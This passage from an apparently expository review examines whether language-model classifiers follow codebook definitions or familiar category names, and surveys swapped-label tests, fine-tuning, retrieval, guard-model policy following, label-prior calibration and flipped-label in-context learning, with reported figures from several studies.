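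Some of what a model knows about the columns may itself come from the dataset. Thousands of tutorials use the Titanic file to show that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive, and a model can learn this without memorising any rows. Such knowledge would not help with another shipwreck where the pattern was different. In the task format, GPT-4 scored 79% on Adult and 77% on the newer ACS Income dataset, so its knowledge about income seems to have been useful beyond the file it had seen.

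## Category names against written definitions

Column headings such as "glucose" usually keep their ordinary meaning, but category names often don't. A model has learned from its training text what people usually call a protest, but researchers who count protests define the word for their own purposes, sometimes more narrowly or more broadly than usual. They write these definitions in a codebook, along with the rules for assigning each category. A model that relies on the name alone can produce labels that look sensible but don't fit the codebook's definitions.

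### What counts as a protest

Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that two well-known sources differ on whether a rally in support of a new law counts as a protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protest events in the United States, includes such rallies, while CAMEO, a coding scheme behind several automated datasets of political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category.

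The disagreements go well beyond rallies. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares these two codebooks with others, including ACLED's, which is used for a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest.

| | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering in favour of a policy | Excluded | "Diplomatic cooperation" | "Rally" |
| Violence by protesters | Excluded | "Riot", a type of protest | Included |
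| Labour strike | Excluded unless people also demonstrate | A type of protest | Not recorded |
| Online protest | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |

Which of these definitions is right depends on the research question. A researcher who thinks peaceful crowds encourage other people to speak out has good reason to leave out riots, while someone studying damage to shops would want to include them.

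Human coders force a researcher to settle such questions by asking whether strikes count or how many people must be present. Halterman and Keith warn that a model fails silently when these questions are left open. If the prompt gives only the word "protest" and no definition, the model still returns a plausible label for every article.

Overall accuracy may not reveal that a model is following the usual meaning of a category name instead of the written definition. In an invented example, 180 of 1,000 articles report gatherings against something, 20 report gatherings in support of something, and 800 report neither. Under CAMEO's rule, only the 180 are protests. A model that labels all 200 gatherings as protests is 98% accurate, but it mislabels all 20 articles on which the rule and the looser meaning differ. Definition adherence is the share of outputs that follow the supplied definitions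 when these conflict with the usual meanings of the category names. It is zero for this model, and measuring it requires items where the two conflict.

### Seven tests

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of whether a model uses its codebook and ran them on open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The texts came from three political science projects: CCC's news articles (eight categories), BFRS's reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), and the Manifesto Project's sentences from party manifestos (142 categories).

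The first four tests need no labelled texts. They check whether the model returns only names from the codebook, can match a definition copied from the codebook to its name, can do the same for the codebook's own examples, and gives the same labels when the categories are reordered. Three of the four models did well on the first three tests, which require little more than matching text, but all four models gave some different labels when the order changed.

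The fifth test uses a trigger word. The researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply "if the document discusses an elephant". They also added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They then tested all four combinations of original or altered codebook with original or altered document. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations right. The two models tested this way, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly.

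The sixth test replaces the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". The seventh keeps the familiar names but attaches them to the wrong definitions. One of the BFRS documents shows how these tests work. Schoolboys in Pakistan were demonstrating for the release of a student whom the Rangers, a paramilitary force, had detained. They were about to go home when they met Rangers at a barricade, and scuffles and firing followed. The codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between groups, neither of which can be a state force. A violent political demonstration is a crowd that forms in response to a political event and becomes involved in violence, whoever starts it. The second definition fits. Suppose the seventh test exchanges the names of these two categories:

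| Version of the codebook | Answer from the definitions | Answer from the usual meaning of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION |
| Generic | LABEL_2 | None possible |
| Swapped | RIOT | VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION |

Mistral-7B answered the original version correctly, but the report contains the word "demonstration", so a model could have picked the right label without reading any definition. The generic version shows how well a model does when it has only the definitions. The swapped version shows whether it follows the definitions or the names when the two conflict.

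On the BFRS reports as a whole, both models did worse with generic names and with swapped ones. The researchers also removed parts of the codebook to see which ones Mistral-7B used. The complete codebook gave the best result, a weighted F1 of 0.53 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, with common categories counting for more). But the model scored higher with the category names alone than with just the names and definitions. The researchers caution against generalising from one model and one codebook.

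Mistral-7B made similar mistakes with an unaltered codebook. It labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare entry excludes education. It labelled an article about a demonstration as a rally because, the researchers suspect, the first sentence contained the word "rally". Some apparent errors came from the human labels, which the researchers judged wrong for 10% of the CCC articles they checked. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes auditing the codebook before use to work out whether a mistake lies with the model, the written rule or the reference labels.

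### Better codebooks and the order of their entries

A more detailed codebook can improve results considerably. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, using news reports in which one political actor does something to another. Their codebook had 15 categories and drew some fine distinctions. For example, an activist's hunger strike against the security forces is labelled THREATEN when the activist announces it, PROTEST when they carry it out, and YIELD when they end it after negotiations.

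One study gave four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three versions of a 15-category codebook and measured macro-F1, which counts every category equally. The average score was 0.457 with category names alone and 0.574 with short definitions. It reached 0.633 when the codebook also included examples and rules for difficult cases, such as a rule that peacekeepers sent to help count as AID and not as MOBILIZE. The improvement was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.914, when the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, a distinction the names already convey. An older system that used hand-written statements and a decision tree based on the codebook still did much better on the 15 categories, scoring 0.824.

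He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the enriched codebook without changing their wording. This changed 21.2% of the predictions on a sample of 312 reports, or about 66 for each model. Reversing the short definitions changed 25.5%. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would not have noticed the changed predictions. These changes could still alter the results of a study that follows one kind of event in one country.

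The enriched codebook did not help when the names changed. With generic names, the models had a weighted F1 of 0.566 using the short definitions and 0.519 using the enriched ones. With swapped names, the scores fell to 0.105 and 0.081. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the score with swapped names only to 0.152, and their answers often kept the original label.

He and colleagues warn that their swapped-label test does not isolate the effect of familiar meanings, because they renamed the entries but left other mentions of the old names in place. In their running example, the definition of a protest appears under the name MOBILIZE, but the instruction at the top of the codebook still lists "protest to request" as an example of PROTEST, and the entry for requests still assigns demonstrations to PROTEST. A model that answers PROTEST may therefore be following one part of the prompt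 that conflicts with another. The generic-label test has a milder form of the same flaw.

### Reassigning every definition

A low score on a swapped-label test also doesn't show whether the model kept using the old meanings of the names or became confused and chose something else. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, count these outcomes separately. They used the same three datasets as Halterman and Keith, with the manifesto categories reduced to 49.

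Call the name of category j ℓⱼ and its definition dⱼ. A reassignment π moves every definition to another category's name:

**original pair: (ℓⱼ, dⱼ)**

**reassigned pair: (ℓ_π(j), dⱼ), where π(j) ≠ j for every category**

If human coders placed a text in category j, the answer that follows the supplied definitions is ℓ_π(j), and the answer that keeps the original meaning is ℓⱼ. Suppose the definition of a march now appears under RALLY. For an article about a march, RALLY follows the definition, MARCH keeps the original meaning, and any other name in the codebook matches neither. The researchers tried ten reassignments on 1,000 texts from each dataset. These are the average results for Mistral-7B:

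| Dataset | Follows the definition | Keeps the original label | Another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (protest events) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| BFRS (political violence) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifesto (policy positions) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The definitions probably had some effect on how the model classified protest events, but a weak one. The model kept the original label five times as often as it followed the definition. It matched the definition slightly less often than the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight names at random, but that baseline is somewhat too high, because the model gave the original label so often that it had fewer chances to match by luck. If its other valid answers had been spread evenly over the remaining seven names, about 6% of all answers would have matched.

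On the BFRS reports, by contrast, Mistral-7B kept the original label for only 21% of reports after the reassignment, although its weighted F1 with the normal codebook was about 0.55. The new definitions clearly influenced it, but they usually led it to an answer that neither the names nor the definitions supported.

A larger model did not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights was tested on 200 texts per dataset with a single reassignment. It followed the definition for 24.5% of the protest events and kept the original label for 57%. For the violence reports, the figures were 24.5% and 45%. It never followed the definition for the manifesto sentences and kept the original label for half of them.

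Part of the flaw He and colleagues describe probably affects this test too. Mishra and colleagues moved the name above each entry but left the rest unchanged. In the BFRS codebook, the entry for riots tells coders that a clash between students and the police is a violent political demonstration, which contradicts the new names.

### Fine-tuning on past labels

Researchers often fine-tune a model to improve its accuracy. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B and raised its weighted F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82. The model may have learned to apply the codebook, or it may have learned which label people usually gave to each kind of text.

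Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each dataset and repeated their test with the same texts and reassignments. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Follows the definition | Keeps the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CCC | −3.9 | +10.8 |
| Mistral-7B, BFRS | −0.2 | +29.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Manifesto | −0.1 | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CCC | −3.0 | +9.9 |
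| Llama-3.1-8B, BFRS | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Manifesto | +2.0 | +4.6 |

In all six cases, fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy and made the models more likely to keep the original label. Only Llama on the manifesto sentences became reliably better at following the definitions, by two points. One would expect this, because each name went with the same kind of text throughout the training data, so the models could do well without using the definitions.

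This matters most when a project revises its codebook. If a team decides after two years that rallies in support of a policy no longer count as protests, a model fine-tuned on the old labels may keep counting them. The experiment does not test that case directly, since it moves whole definitions between category names without changing what each definition covers.

### Similar examples in the prompt

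Retrieval is another common way to improve accuracy. For each new text, a program finds the most similar texts in a labelled collection and puts them in the prompt with their labels. Mishra and colleagues retrieved 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest article and 20 for each violence report. The table shows the weighted F1 of Mistral-7B with the original definitions. The last row shows the score from using the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model.

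| Information used | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | 0.394 | 0.665 | 0.449 |
| Codebook | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Retrieved examples | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Codebook and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Vote among the retrieved examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

Examples helped far more than the codebook did. Once the prompt included examples, adding the codebook no longer raised the score. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding the codebook lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.570 on manifesto sentences and from 0.685 to 0.639 on protest articles.

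The simple vote recovered most of what Mistral-7B gained when the researchers added examples to the codebook, with 75% on the manifesto sentences and 93% on the violence reports. The language model was most useful when the retrieved examples had different labels. Retrieving two examples from every category worked less well than retrieving the nearest ones, even though it put 98 examples in the manifesto prompt instead of eight.

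The researchers then changed the definitions and the labels on the examples separately. In one version, every definition got a new name. The table shows how well Mistral-7B's answers matched the definitions in the prompt, again as weighted F1.

| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Original | Reassigned | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.119 |
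| Reassigned | Original | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Reassigned | Reassigned | 0.485 | 0.497 | 0.704 |

In the third row, the names and the examples both point to the old meanings, and the definitions have almost no effect on the model's answers. In the fourth row, the examples agree with the new definitions, and performance largely recovers even though every name has an unfamiliar meaning. The model could achieve the same recovery by copying the most common label from the examples, so this result doesn't show that the examples taught it to use the definitions.

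The second row shows that examples can also override definitions that agree with the familiar names, especially on the violence reports. Including the codebook still reduced this effect somewhat, more so in the larger model. When Mishra and colleagues swapped only the labels PROTEST and RALLY on the examples, 69% of Llama's predictions of either label switched to the other without a codebook, and 20% did with the original codebook in the prompt. Other studies examine the wider question of whether examples with flipped labels can override a model's prior knowledge.

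One comparison isolates the effect of the names better than the other tests. The researchers swapped the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY, kept the original labels on the examples, and then replaced all the familiar names with neutral identifiers. On the protest articles, replacing the names raised Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions from 0.221 to 0.480, and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. On the violence reports, it added only about 0.03. A familiar name can therefore hurt classification by itself, mainly when it is a common word with a clear meaning. If a codebook defines "protest" in an unusual way, a descriptive name such as "gathering against a policy" may be safer, though none of these experiments tested that.

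### Is a swapped name a fair test?

The models can reasonably be defended, because a codebook that puts the definition of a protest under the heading "MOBILIZE" looks like a mistake, and a careful assistant might correct it without comment or ask about it. When Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, defined "contradiction" as a case where one statement must be true if the other is, GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted. Human coders might also be confused by swapped names, but He and colleagues did not test any.

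Ordinary codebooks also improve results. The gain from 0.457 to 0.633 could not have happened if the models had used only the names. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, however, the codebook added about 0.10 to both models' scores on the violence reports but nothing on the protest articles, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" already conveyed most of what the models needed.

Realistic changes of definition are more informative here than swapped names. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to find toxic messages in five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity, and then gave the models definitions from other datasets. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or gender, the models flagged too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they flagged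 too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models responded to the definitions even when these were wrong for the dataset, and they reported almost the same confidence as before.

But the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, while changing about 11% of the labels. There were only two possible labels, so the definition must have corrected six or seven mistakes per 100 messages and introduced about five new ones. Across all the prompts they tried, including ones with solved examples, Casanova and colleagues corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors. High-confidence errors were especially hard to correct.

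They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a partial correlation of 0.41. A model's ability to reproduce the messages themselves did not similarly predict its accuracy. The correlation doesn't prove that a model's own concept of toxicity causes its errors, but users can run a quick check by asking a model to define a category before giving it the codebook.

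The defence is therefore partly right, and swapped-label scores of 0.08 or 0.10 should not be read as the share of definitions that a model follows in normal use. Failures on the trigger-word test are harder to excuse, because an instruction to reject a category when a document mentions an elephant is odd but clear. The rule that welfare excludes education is also clear. Definitions seem to move these models in the intended direction without reliably deciding borderline cases, which are the ones a codebook exists to settle.

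### Frontier models

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small, and most were already old in 2026. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested newer models on a simpler task, using 1,244 questions that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the researchers removed the new meaning, the two GPT models used the word's usual meaning about 98% of the time.

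The best models, then, can now follow a definition that gives a familiar word an unusual meaning. But following one definition in a short question is easier than applying 49 to a long document. Wu and Xiao also asked models about commercial contracts, in which a common word can have a special meaning. One agreement uses "Trademarks" only for the names listed in an appendix, so the distributor does not have to report misuse of a similar but unlisted name. Supplying the contract's definition corrected only about half of the models' errors on such questions.

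The definition also has to come from the source. On questions about an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 69.9% of the time without definitions and 96.6% with the original ones. When it wrote its own definitions without seeing the source, it was right only 70.8% of the time. A researcher who asks a model to draft a codebook from general knowledge would probably gain as little, since the draft would mostly repeat the model's prior knowledge.

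### Applying a written content policy

Some companies use a guard model, a classifier that checks the messages going into or out of an AI system. Older guard models have a fixed list of harms. Newer ones take a written policy in the prompt, which serves as a codebook, so a children's video service and a gaming forum can each set their own rules.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to name every rule the conversation broke. The first policy contained separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions. The third kept the same structure but used invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety. GPT-5.5, the best model, found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases under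 the first policy, 35.3% under the second and 12.9% under the third.

These scores look worse than they are, because one mistake anywhere in a policy counts as a complete failure. The policies average about 20 rules, so if a model judged each rule independently, 97% accuracy per rule would give the first score and 90% would give the last. The invented concepts also make the policy harder to read, and because they have no familiar meaning, they are more like generic names than swapped ones. Still, the drop from 35.3% to 12.9% suggests that part of the higher score depended on familiar concepts.

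Deleting a rule tests more directly whether a model follows the written policy. If a message breaks only one rule, removing that rule makes the message acceptable. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports this experiment on 182 cases that a guard model called LPG had flagged as unsafe. Removing the broken rule changed LPG's verdict to safe in only 44.5% of them. Although LPG was good at identifying the right rule when asked which one applied, it seems to have judged many messages by a general idea of what is unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly reports that existing models often recognise risky images but do not reliably adjust their decisions when the policy changes.

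### Training on changing definitions

Several developers now train guard models on cases where the item stays the same and the rules change. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a model on records of AI agents' actions paired with different sets of permissions, so that delivering the same file breaks the rules in one case and not in another. The model, which has 4 billion weights, was 89.3% accurate on one test of this kind and 71.8% accurate on another. *SingGuard* (2026) goes further in its training data, widening or narrowing individual rules, adding exemptions, shuffling the order of the rules and replacing their titles with letters. A model trained this way can't rely on the names of categories or their usual position in the list.

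The clearest evidence that such training works comes from a different field, the classification of spoken requests. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) compares three ways of training a model, then swaps the category definitions on new tasks. A model trained on examples alone kept 47% of its macro-F1 after the swap, falling from 0.692 to 0.326. One trained with definitions kept 68%. A third, whose training included swapped definitions throughout, scored 0.780 before the swap and 0.784 after it. That training closely matched the test, so the result may not extend to subtler changes, such as a definition of "protest" that differs from the usual one only by excluding rallies of support.

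## Label priors and whether examples can override them

A category name can distort a classification even when everyone agrees on what it means. A model may favour one name over another before it takes the input into account, and this tendency is its label prior. In the hauliers' association example, the prior odds came from knowledge about one organisation, but a label prior affects every item, so it can shift a whole set of results in one direction.

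### Where label priors come from

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced GPT-3's label priors partly to how common the label words are. When they gave GPT-3 encyclopedia entries divided equally among 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose a topic more often if its name was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

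Solved examples in the prompt can also create a label prior. When most of the examples had the same label, a small version of GPT-3 gave that label too often. It also favoured whichever label came last. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In another prompt, which had only two examples, swapping their order reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The order of the category list can matter too, as He and colleagues found when they reversed the entries of their codebook.

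The subject area of a text is a less obvious cause of label bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked the open model GPT-J to label strings of random English words as "hate" or "neutral", and it favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from a dataset of tweets used in hate speech research, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes in the dataset are nearly equal in size. Fei and colleagues compare this to medical notes, where even ordinary vocabulary biases a model towards "sick" rather than "healthy" because it occurs mostly in texts about ill people.

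Word frequency explains less in a more recent test. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tried 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, write text from left to right, and the other three are diffusion models, which fill it in over several passes. Each prompt had about equal numbers of examples for the two labels. With eight examples labelled "circle" or "square", all five models answered "circle" every time, but with "strong" and "weak" they used both labels about equally.

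In 14 cases, a model got stuck on one label and one of the two label words was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model got stuck on the more common word in seven of them, as often as chance would predict. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the final direction in 33 of 45 cases. A user can therefore find a bad pair of labels by running the prompt and counting how often each label comes back, but not by checking a dictionary or word frequencies. Accuracy alone may not reveal the problem, because on a balanced test a model that always answers "circle" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

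### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, replace the item with an empty input such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label.
2. Run the same prompt with the real item.
3. Divide each label's probability for the real item by its probability for the empty input.
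4. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and choose the label with the highest value.

For a label y, this gives:

**corrected p(y) = [p(y | item) ÷ p(y | empty input)] ÷ the sum of the same ratio over all labels**

In one of the researchers' prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review. Suppose it then gives a real review 56%:

| | Positive | Negative |
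|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Real review | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| Real review ÷ empty input | 0.906 | 1.152 |
| After renormalising | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The label changes from positive to negative. The review looked positive only because this prompt makes everything look positive, and it looked less positive than an empty input did. In terms of the odds formula, the method divides out the prior odds. With two labels, it amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. (The original version rescales the numbers differently in the last step, but the same label wins.)

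To make calibration more robust, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over three empty inputs. On news articles with four topics, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples. On film reviews with eight examples, accuracy was 95.6% before calibration and 95.3% after.

### When the empty input is not neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that the model's answer to "N/A" reflects only the label prior. This assumption fails for the hate speech tweets because "N/A" contains none of the vocabulary that biases GPT-J towards "hate". Fei and colleagues therefore proposed domain-context calibration, which replaces "N/A" with 20 strings of random words from the dataset, each as long as an average text, and averages the results. On three tweet datasets, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 was 56.0 without calibration,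 30.9 with "N/A" and 65.9 with random words from the tweets.

"N/A" can also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. The paper instead proposes averaging the label probabilities over a whole batch of real items and dividing each item's probabilities by that average.

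When one category really is rare, batch calibration mistakes its rarity for a bias in the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain threats, and a model gives "threat" a probability of 0.9 for each of those and 0.1 for nearly all the others. The average is about 0.14. Dividing each category's probability by its average multiplies the odds of "threat" by about six, so a harmless message the model had put at 20% rises to about 60% and becomes a false alarm.

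Another variant deals with category names of different lengths. The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long names at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for length before calibrating.

### Whether newer models still need calibration

Label priors did not disappear as models grew and developers began instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion weights on 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across the categories:

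**relative standard deviation = standard deviation of the categories' accuracies ÷ overall accuracy**

With eight examples in the prompt, the Llama 2 models' accuracy was still uneven across categories, at around 0.4 on the measure of unevenness. For two equally common categories, that could mean 98% accuracy on one and 42% on the other. Instruction tuning reduced the unevenness, but contextual calibration made it substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz got better results by estimating the prior from the model's predictions on the examples already in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled items raised accuracy much more than the two older calibration methods did.

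Guo and Yuan found a similar gap between methods. Of 45 cases in which a model was stuck on one label, contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration restored the balance between labels in all 45 and the accuracy in 36. In most cases, then, the models could still tell the items apart and had only misplaced the dividing line between the labels. However, the test sets were balanced, which suits batch calibration best.

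Neither method helped much on a more practical task. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, which half of them did. Without examples, Mistral Small, an instruction-tuned model with 22 billion weights, flagged every extract from one of the four systems. The researchers tested it and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model in 24 combinations of model, system and prompt, and counted the combinations in which the model flagged more than 85% or less than 15% of the extracts. The count was 11 without calibration, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. When the prompt contained three similar past extracts with their correct labels, the count was zero, even without calibration.

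Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, showed the same problem in a single run. Without examples, it flagged 92% of the extracts from a supercomputer and 11% of those from a file storage system. Retrieved examples changed these figures to 57% and 24%, and its F1 score rose on all four systems. A general preference for the word "anomaly" can't explain errors in opposite directions. The models probably needed information about what a fault looks like in each system, which adjusting their scores does not supply.

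There is therefore little reason to use contextual calibration by default on a current instruction-tuned model, though the bias it was designed to correct remains. Calibration also requires the label probabilities, which users who see only the written answer don't have. Relevant labelled examples are more promising if the model learns from them what each label means, but tests by Mishra and colleagues with relabelled examples suggest that it may instead copy the nearest label.

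### Flipped labels

A direct way to test whether examples can change a label's meaning is to flip the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known version of this experiment. The researchers used six two-label tasks and put 16 examples of each label in the prompt. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a capable model that ignores the flipped examples scores around 90%, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that follows the examples scores close to zero.

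The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correctly labeled examples to 22.5% with flipped labels, so it had largely adopted the new meanings. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and the smallest models in each family hardly changed their answers. This was surprising because a larger model has presumably learned the ordinary meaning of "positive" more thoroughly and might be expected to keep using it.

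The researchers also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could succeed only by learning from the examples which kind of text goes with which word. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion weights but much better with 540 billion.

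Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest version, but worse at following flipped labels. When all the examples were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Wei, Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens reliance on familiar meanings more than it strengthens learning from examples. That may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning. Text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, was also trained to follow instructions, yet it readily followed flipped labels.

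### The override rate in "Semantic Anchors"

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights, eight tasks and up to eight examples. The study reports that the models partly follow flipped examples but never learn the new mapping. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition:

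**override rate = share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label**

Any model would score zero under this definition, so the score provides no evidence about the models. A positive review has the true label POS and the flipped label NEG, and one answer cannot be both. A model would therefore score zero whether it ignored the examples or followed them perfectly. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because flipping always changes an item's label.

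The study's accuracy figures are informative, however. These are for film reviews with eight examples, scored against the true labels:

| Model | Correct examples | Flipped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% |

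The base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning, had an accuracy of 78.5% with one flipped example, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Since there were only two labels, every other answer matched the flipped label, so with eight examples the model followed them for 62.6% of the reviews. Its accuracy might have fallen further with more examples, and Wei, Wei and colleagues used 32. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which contradicts the flipped examples and makes it reasonable to keep the labels' usual meanings.

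These results support the claim that a few flipped examples don't reliably teach small models a new mapping, but not the study's stronger conclusion that such models cannot learn one. Size doesn't explain the differences within this group, since the examples had less effect on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model than on either the smaller or the larger one.

### How a model can learn from flipped examples and still score near chance

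Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models of 3 to 4 billion weights by copying internal activity between prompts that differed in one place to see which parts changed the answer. In the middle layers, the model attaches to each example's label a record of the kind of sentence before it. When the model reaches the new item, later layers compare the item's kind with those records and copy the matching labels. This works for invented labels such as "foo".

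Meaningful labels add a second influence, the meaning of the words themselves, which lies outside this mechanism. The two influences add on a logarithmic scale, so their odds multiply. Suppose the examples alone would give odds of 3 to 1 for a label, and its ordinary meaning alone would give the same odds. With correct examples, the combined odds are 9 to 1. With flipped examples, the two influences favor opposite labels and the combined odds are 1 to 1. A model in which the two were about equally strong would therefore appear to be guessing, even though it had learned from the flipped examples.

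Examples have a much stronger effect on which labels a model uses at all. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight descriptions of cats, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. None of the models chose "dog" over "cat" more than 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B did so 42% of the time when one of the eight examples was labelled "dog" and 0% of the time when none was. After calibration, a gap of 40 points remained.

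Eight identical labels are some evidence that the answer is always the same, but retrieval can easily produce such a prompt by accident. Including at least one example of every category is a sensible precaution, though one was not enough to restore normal accuracy here.

### Symbol tuning

If models rely on familiar label names because those names were always reliable in training, training with unreliable names should help. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. They drew the new labels from a set of about 30,000, so no label had a lasting meaning, and the model could work out each task only from the examples in the prompt.

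On 11 other tasks, the largest model's accuracy with instructions but meaningless labels rose from 70.7% to 80.0%. Its accuracy at following flipped labels rose by 34.0 points, although the training included no flipped labels. The versions with 8 and 62 billion weights gained 26.5 and 33.7 points. But the models started so far below chance that on average they ended up no better than guessing, and they clearly followed the flipped labels on only some of the datasets.

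After the training, the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, perhaps because the training had weakened useful knowledge as well as the model's reliance on label names. The larger models improved slightly on ordinary labels.

Symbol tuning had the opposite effect to Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuning, probably because their training data kept the usual meanings of the label names. When the new meaning is known in advance, a model can also be fine-tuned on it directly. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Prompting with examples alone worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when combined with examples.

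### Size, training and the strength of the prior

Later experiments support the link with size, but not a sharp threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that examples with flipped labels swayed larger models more, in both base and chat versions. Larger models are also more likely to copy mistakes in the examples, which is a drawback for ordinary classification. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights made some progress on flipped labels when the task depended on reading the text.

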